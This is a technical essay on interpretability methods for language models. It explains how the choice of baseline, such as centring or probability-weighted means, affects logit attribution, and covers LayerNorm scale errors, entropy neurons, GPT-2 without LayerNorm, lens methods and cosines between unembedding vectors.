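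Ranking components by their raw contributions to a logit can also mislead. Suppose one head contributes (2, 2, 1) to the logits of tokens A, B and C, and another contributes (1, 0, 0). The first head adds more to A's logit, but most of that is a shift shared by all three tokens. Once each head's mean is subtracted, the first contributes 0.33 to A and the second contributes 0.67.

Charts of a token's logit across layers have the same problem. If the logit lens gives tokens A, B and C logits of (5, 4, 3) at one layer and (8, 9, 7) at the next, A's logit rises by 3 while its probability falls from 67% to 24%.

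### Two baselines for the same contribution

Suppose the head that contributes (2, 2, 1) belongs to a model whose final probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The plain mean of the contributions is 1.67, and subtracting it leaves

(0.33, 0.33, −0.67).

The mean weighted by the probabilities is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and subtracting that leaves

(0.8, 0.8, −0.2).

The weighted version is the first-order change in log-probability. Since log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), its derivative with respect to zⱼ is −pⱼ, plus one when j = i. Small changes aⱼ in the logits therefore give

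Δ log pᵢ ≈ aᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ.

Adding a constant to every aⱼ changes neither result, so both baselines remove the arbitrary shift. Subtracting the plain mean compares a token with the average token in the vocabulary, while subtracting the weighted mean shows whether the token becomes more likely.

The change in a token's logit relative to the plain mean can have the opposite sign to the change in its probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. Suppose one such neuron favours common tokens, and the model's current prediction gives the r-th most common of 50,000 tokens a probability proportional to 1/r. The neuron then raises the logits of about 18,000 tokens relative to the plain mean, but to first order it raises the probabilities of only the 170 or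 so most common. The tokens between those ranks become less likely even though their logits rise relative to the mean.

The first-order formula describes a small change in the head's strength, so it can be wrong about the effect of deleting the head. It works well in the (2, 2, 1) example, where A's probability would be 0.042 instead of 0.1 without the head's contribution. That is a difference in log-probability of 0.86, and the formula gives 0.8. But if the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the contributions are (3, 2, 0), the formula gives −0.6 for B, which implies that removing the contributions would raise B's probability. Removing them actually lowers it from 0.10 to 0.088, because weakening the head slightly raises B's probability at A's expense, but weakening it further mostly raises C's.

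### Four ways to report a contribution

The values below are for token A in the (2, 2, 1) example.

| Reading | Value | What it answers | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 2 | How much of this copy's logit came from the head? | Equivalent copies of the model give different answers |
| Centred logit | 0.33 | Does A gain on the average token? | Rare and unused tokens count as much as likely ones |
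| Log-probability, first order | 0.8 | Would slightly more of this make A likelier here? | It depends on every other component, and shrinks towards zero when A is nearly certain |
| Difference between tokens | 1 against C, 0 against B | Does A gain on one named rival? | It leaves out all other tokens |

Raw logits have some meaning in models with soft-capping, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the prediction. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that dividing the logits by a temperature does not give them this meaning.

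A centred logit is the log of a token's probability relative to the geometric mean over the vocabulary. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that centring the log-probabilities gives the same vector as centring the logits, which helps when a company's interface provides only log-probabilities. Measures of size also need centring, so *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) removes the all-ones direction before measuring how far the logits move between steps. For example, the vector (2, 2, 1) has length 3 before centring and about 0.82 after.

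A component with a large effect on a token's probability can have a small first-order effect on its log-probability. If token A has probability 0.99, its only rival has 0.01, and a head contributes 5 to A's logit and 0 to the rival's, the first-order change in A's log-probability is 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 0.05. But without the head's contribution, A's probability would be 0.40.

The difference between two logits avoids this problem. It is exactly log(p_A/p_B), and the contributions to it add up with no approximation except holding σ fixed. It seems the best choice when a task has a natural wrong answer. But it doesn't show whether a head raises A or lowers B, and choosing a different B can change the result.

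### What a fixed LayerNorm scale leaves out

None of these baselines corrects for the assumption that σ stays fixed, when in fact deleting a component changes it to some σ′. The true direct effect is the difference between the logits with and without c, with LayerNorm recomputed. Subtracting the attributed value from it gives

error = (1/σ − 1/σ′) W(γ ⊙ P(r − c)).

The error is thus a multiple of the logits that the rest of the stream produces. In the previous section's example, the stream was (3, −1, 1, −3) with standard deviation 2.236, and one head had written (2, 0, 0, −2). Suppose the gains are one and the logits of tokens A and B are the first and second entries of the normalized stream. Attribution then gives the head a contribution of 2/2.236 = 0.89 to A's lead over B. But that lead is 1.79 with the head and 2 without it. The head reduces A's lead, even though it adds more to A's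 entry than to B's, because it also raises the standard deviation and so shrinks the contribution of the rest of the stream.

A small error can look large in raw logits when they share a large offset. If the rest of the stream gives every logit an offset of −200, a component that raises σ by 1% lifts all the raw logits by about 2. Centring the unembedding removes this shared part of the error and leaves the part that affects predictions.

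Direct attribution suits a breakdown of one prediction because its contributions add up to the final logit. Direct effects generally don't add up, but each correctly measures how the logit would change if that component's output were missing at the end.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons act almost entirely through σ. Earlier researchers had noticed final-layer neurons in GPT-2 with very large output weights but hardly any effect on relative logits. This was surprising because weight decay should have shrunk weights that had no effect. These were named entropy neurons, after the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

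Stolfo and colleagues explain how entropy neurons work. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding's 768 singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th. A vector written in the last dozen or so singular directions therefore has little direct effect on the logits, but it still increases the norm of the residual stream. LayerNorm then divides the residual stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the differences between logits.

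For example, suppose two tokens have logits that differ by 2, so the leading one has a probability of 88%. A neuron then adds a vector that is orthogonal to the centred stream, has the same length as it, and is mapped to zero by the unembedding. The standard deviation grows by a factor of √2, so the logit difference shrinks to 1.41 and the probability falls to 80%. But direct attribution gives the neuron a score of zero for both tokens.

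GPT-2 adds the constant Wβ after the division, so it doesn't shrink. An entropy neuron should therefore move the prediction towards the distribution that β encodes rather than towards equal probabilities for all tokens. In GPT-2 small, that distribution is close to word frequency.

The baseline matters for finding these neurons. A direction that adds 5 to every logit has no effect on probabilities, but it isn't in the null space of the raw unembedding. Stolfo and colleagues first subtract the mean row, which puts the direction in the null space. Their search score is the variance of a neuron's effect across tokens. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding would not change that variance, but it would change the sizes of the unembedding's vectors, which they also divide by.

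To test the mechanism, they set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss, once with LayerNorm recomputed and once with its divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially. The rescaling explained about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the account is incomplete for those models. (Llama's RMSNorm also divides by the length of the stream, so the mechanism does not need mean subtraction.)

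The role of entropy neurons is clearest on repeated text. When an input repeats 100 random tokens of text, GPT-2 small becomes very confident during the second copy. Limiting one entropy neuron to its average activation from the first copy cut the output's entropy by up to 70%. The neuron seems to reduce the model's confidence, which raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong.

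### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation σ in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, removing one normalization at a time while fine-tuning the model. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, the loss rose from 2.79 to 2.88 for GPT-2 small and from 2.37 to 2.40 for GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL's median loss was only 1.09 but its average was 130, apparently because the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

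They then compared direct attribution with true direct effects for every attention head of GPT-2 small, using the correct token's logit on 1,000 sequences. They measured the error as the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average absolute effect.

| Model | Error of direct attribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% | 39% to 75% |
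| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since σ and σ′ are now equal. The 49% is the more useful result, and a serious warning against treating direct attribution as a measure of what a head does. The comparison uses single logits, so this figure may not hold for other readings. Shifting the unembedding would change both the discrepancies and the effects, and the error for logit differences between tokens could be larger or smaller.

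Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. Removing LayerNorm did not improve these estimates, so their errors presumably come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

Baroni and colleagues found the same top three entropy neurons in all versions of GPT-2 medium and set each to its average activation. This changed the loss in the original model, most of all for one neuron, but not in the model without LayerNorm, where the neurons had stopped working. The change was also much smaller in the model fine-tuned with LayerNorm than in the original, so fine-tuning accounts for part of the decline. The test by Stolfo and colleagues isolates the mechanism better because it holds LayerNorm's divisor fixed within a single model.

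GPT-2 medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm. Its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from probably 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives 0.0019 for the original model, but with an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The loss of the entropy neurons may explain some of this, but Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too.

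### Baselines in the lens methods of 2026

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the stream by a matrix J before applying the logit lens. J is the derivative of the final stream with respect to the earlier one, averaged over many texts. The ordinary logit lens is the case where J is the identity.

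The main output is a ranked list of tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the ranking. Neither does the norm's scale, because, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes, it divides every token's logit by the same positive number. This argument requires a final norm without a bias. The paper also scores single tokens by the inner product or cosine between the stream and the token's lens vector Jᵀwᵢ. Adding u to every row of W adds Jᵀu to every lens vector, so these scores depend on the shift unless W is centred first, as does the effect of steering a model by adding one lens vector to its stream. To swap two concepts, the paper moves the stream along the difference between their lens vectors. The shift cancels from that direction but can still affect how far the stream moves.

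He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, deal with the baseline most directly. They write each row of the unembedding as the mean row, plus a weighted sum of a few learned features, plus a remainder. Any weighted sum of logits then splits into an offset due to the mean row, a contribution from each feature, and an error. The offset is the sum of the weights times the mean logit, so it is zero for a difference between two tokens' logits. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens gave *bug* a logit 20.37 higher than *insect* in Qwen3.5-2B. The features, led by several about software defects, accounted for 20.43 of this and the error for −0.06. For single tokens, He and colleagues use the logit minus the mean logit.

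A lens can be unreliable even with a good baseline. He and colleagues also fitted Jacobian lenses to English and to Chinese text. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for the same hidden state on every prompt, compared with at most 10% of prompts for two lenses fitted to the same language. Subtracting a mean from the logits doesn't show which lens to trust.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) also uses the plain vocabulary mean as its baseline, scoring every feedforward neuron and attention channel against a token's row minus the mean row. Across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction when measured against the net, but counting absolute values raises the number of components to thousands. These figures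 depend on the baseline. In the earlier example, the head's opposition to token C was 0.67 against the plain mean and 0.2 against the weighted mean. Oskin's deletion tests are firmer evidence. Keeping only eight chosen components at a position preserved the predicted token, while keeping eight random ones never did in 115 attempts.

*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) tries removing the unembedding's leading singular directions from a neuron's output vector. When the mean row is large, the first of these directions lies close to it, so removing them has an effect similar to centring. However, this removes more than centring does, because tokens can also differ along that direction.

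A head's contribution can also be compared with its average over prompts. A head that contributes (2, 2, 1) on every prompt favours A and B over C, but not because of anything specific to this prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) writes the best linear approximation to the later layers as an average output plus a matrix times the residual stream's deviation from its own average. To test whether a model represents an entity, *Silent Dissent* (2026) instead measures how often the entity's words reach the top 100 tokens and subtracts the rate for a control entity. This subtraction also guards against a lens that favours some tokens regardless of the input.

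### Cosines between token vectors

Researchers often use the cosine between two rows of the unembedding as a measure of how similar the model considers the tokens. In an untied model, adding a common vector u can give any two distinct rows any cosine from −1 to 1. If u moves the origin to a point between them, they point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. If it moves the origin further along the same line, beyond either one, they point the same way and the cosine is 1. (This is why the word-similarity gains from Coupled Adam were hard to interpret.)

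*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general rule for such cases: if a quantity can change while the function stays the same, it is a property of the parameterisation, not of the model.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider a wider set of changes. Write γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y and λ(x) for the final hidden state on text x. The transformation

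γ(y) → Aγ(y) + b and λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x)

preserves every probability for any invertible matrix A and vector b, because the inner product changes only by an amount that all tokens share.

The vector for "male to female" is the direction of γ("queen") − γ("king"), so the shared shift b cancels. The inner product of this vector with the hidden state gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", up to a positive factor.

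The matrix A still changes angles between such differences, so they replace the ordinary inner product with

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors over the vocabulary. Adding b does not change the covariance. Multiplying by A turns it into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the factors of A cancel against those in Ag and Ag′.

In a small two-dimensional example, the word vectors are king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The male-to-female direction is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), so the inner product of the two directions under this matrix is 4 − 4 = 0.

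Park and colleagues want this result because they think independent concepts should be orthogonal, and a word's gender and language can vary independently. But any four words that form a parallelogram would give zero here, so the zero isn't evidence of how a model arranged them. A full vocabulary doesn't guarantee a zero, but a zero there may still not be evidence of how the model arranged the words. Yao and colleagues cite a similar critique that whitening (rescaling by the covariance) can induce near-orthogonality and that high dimensions produce it anyway. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their conditions allow a family of inner products and that they have no principle for choosing this one.

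A may matter less than b. Shifting the rows of an untied unembedding requires no change elsewhere in the network, but a general A requires the layers below to produce A⁻ᵀλ(x). A final RMSNorm or LayerNorm usually can't do that, because its gain only scales each entry separately. Once the gain is folded into the unembedding, the remaining changes of basis in an RMSNorm model are rotations, which preserve angles. Centring the rows and folding in the gain may therefore be enough to make cosines comparable between equivalent copies of a transformer, though the cosines still depend on the choice to weight every token equally in the mean.

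Differences also can't represent every concept. "Is an animal" has no natural opposite to subtract, so a vector for it needs an origin. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the origin explicit by subtracting a constant vector, which softmax leaves undetermined, from every token vector before applying A.
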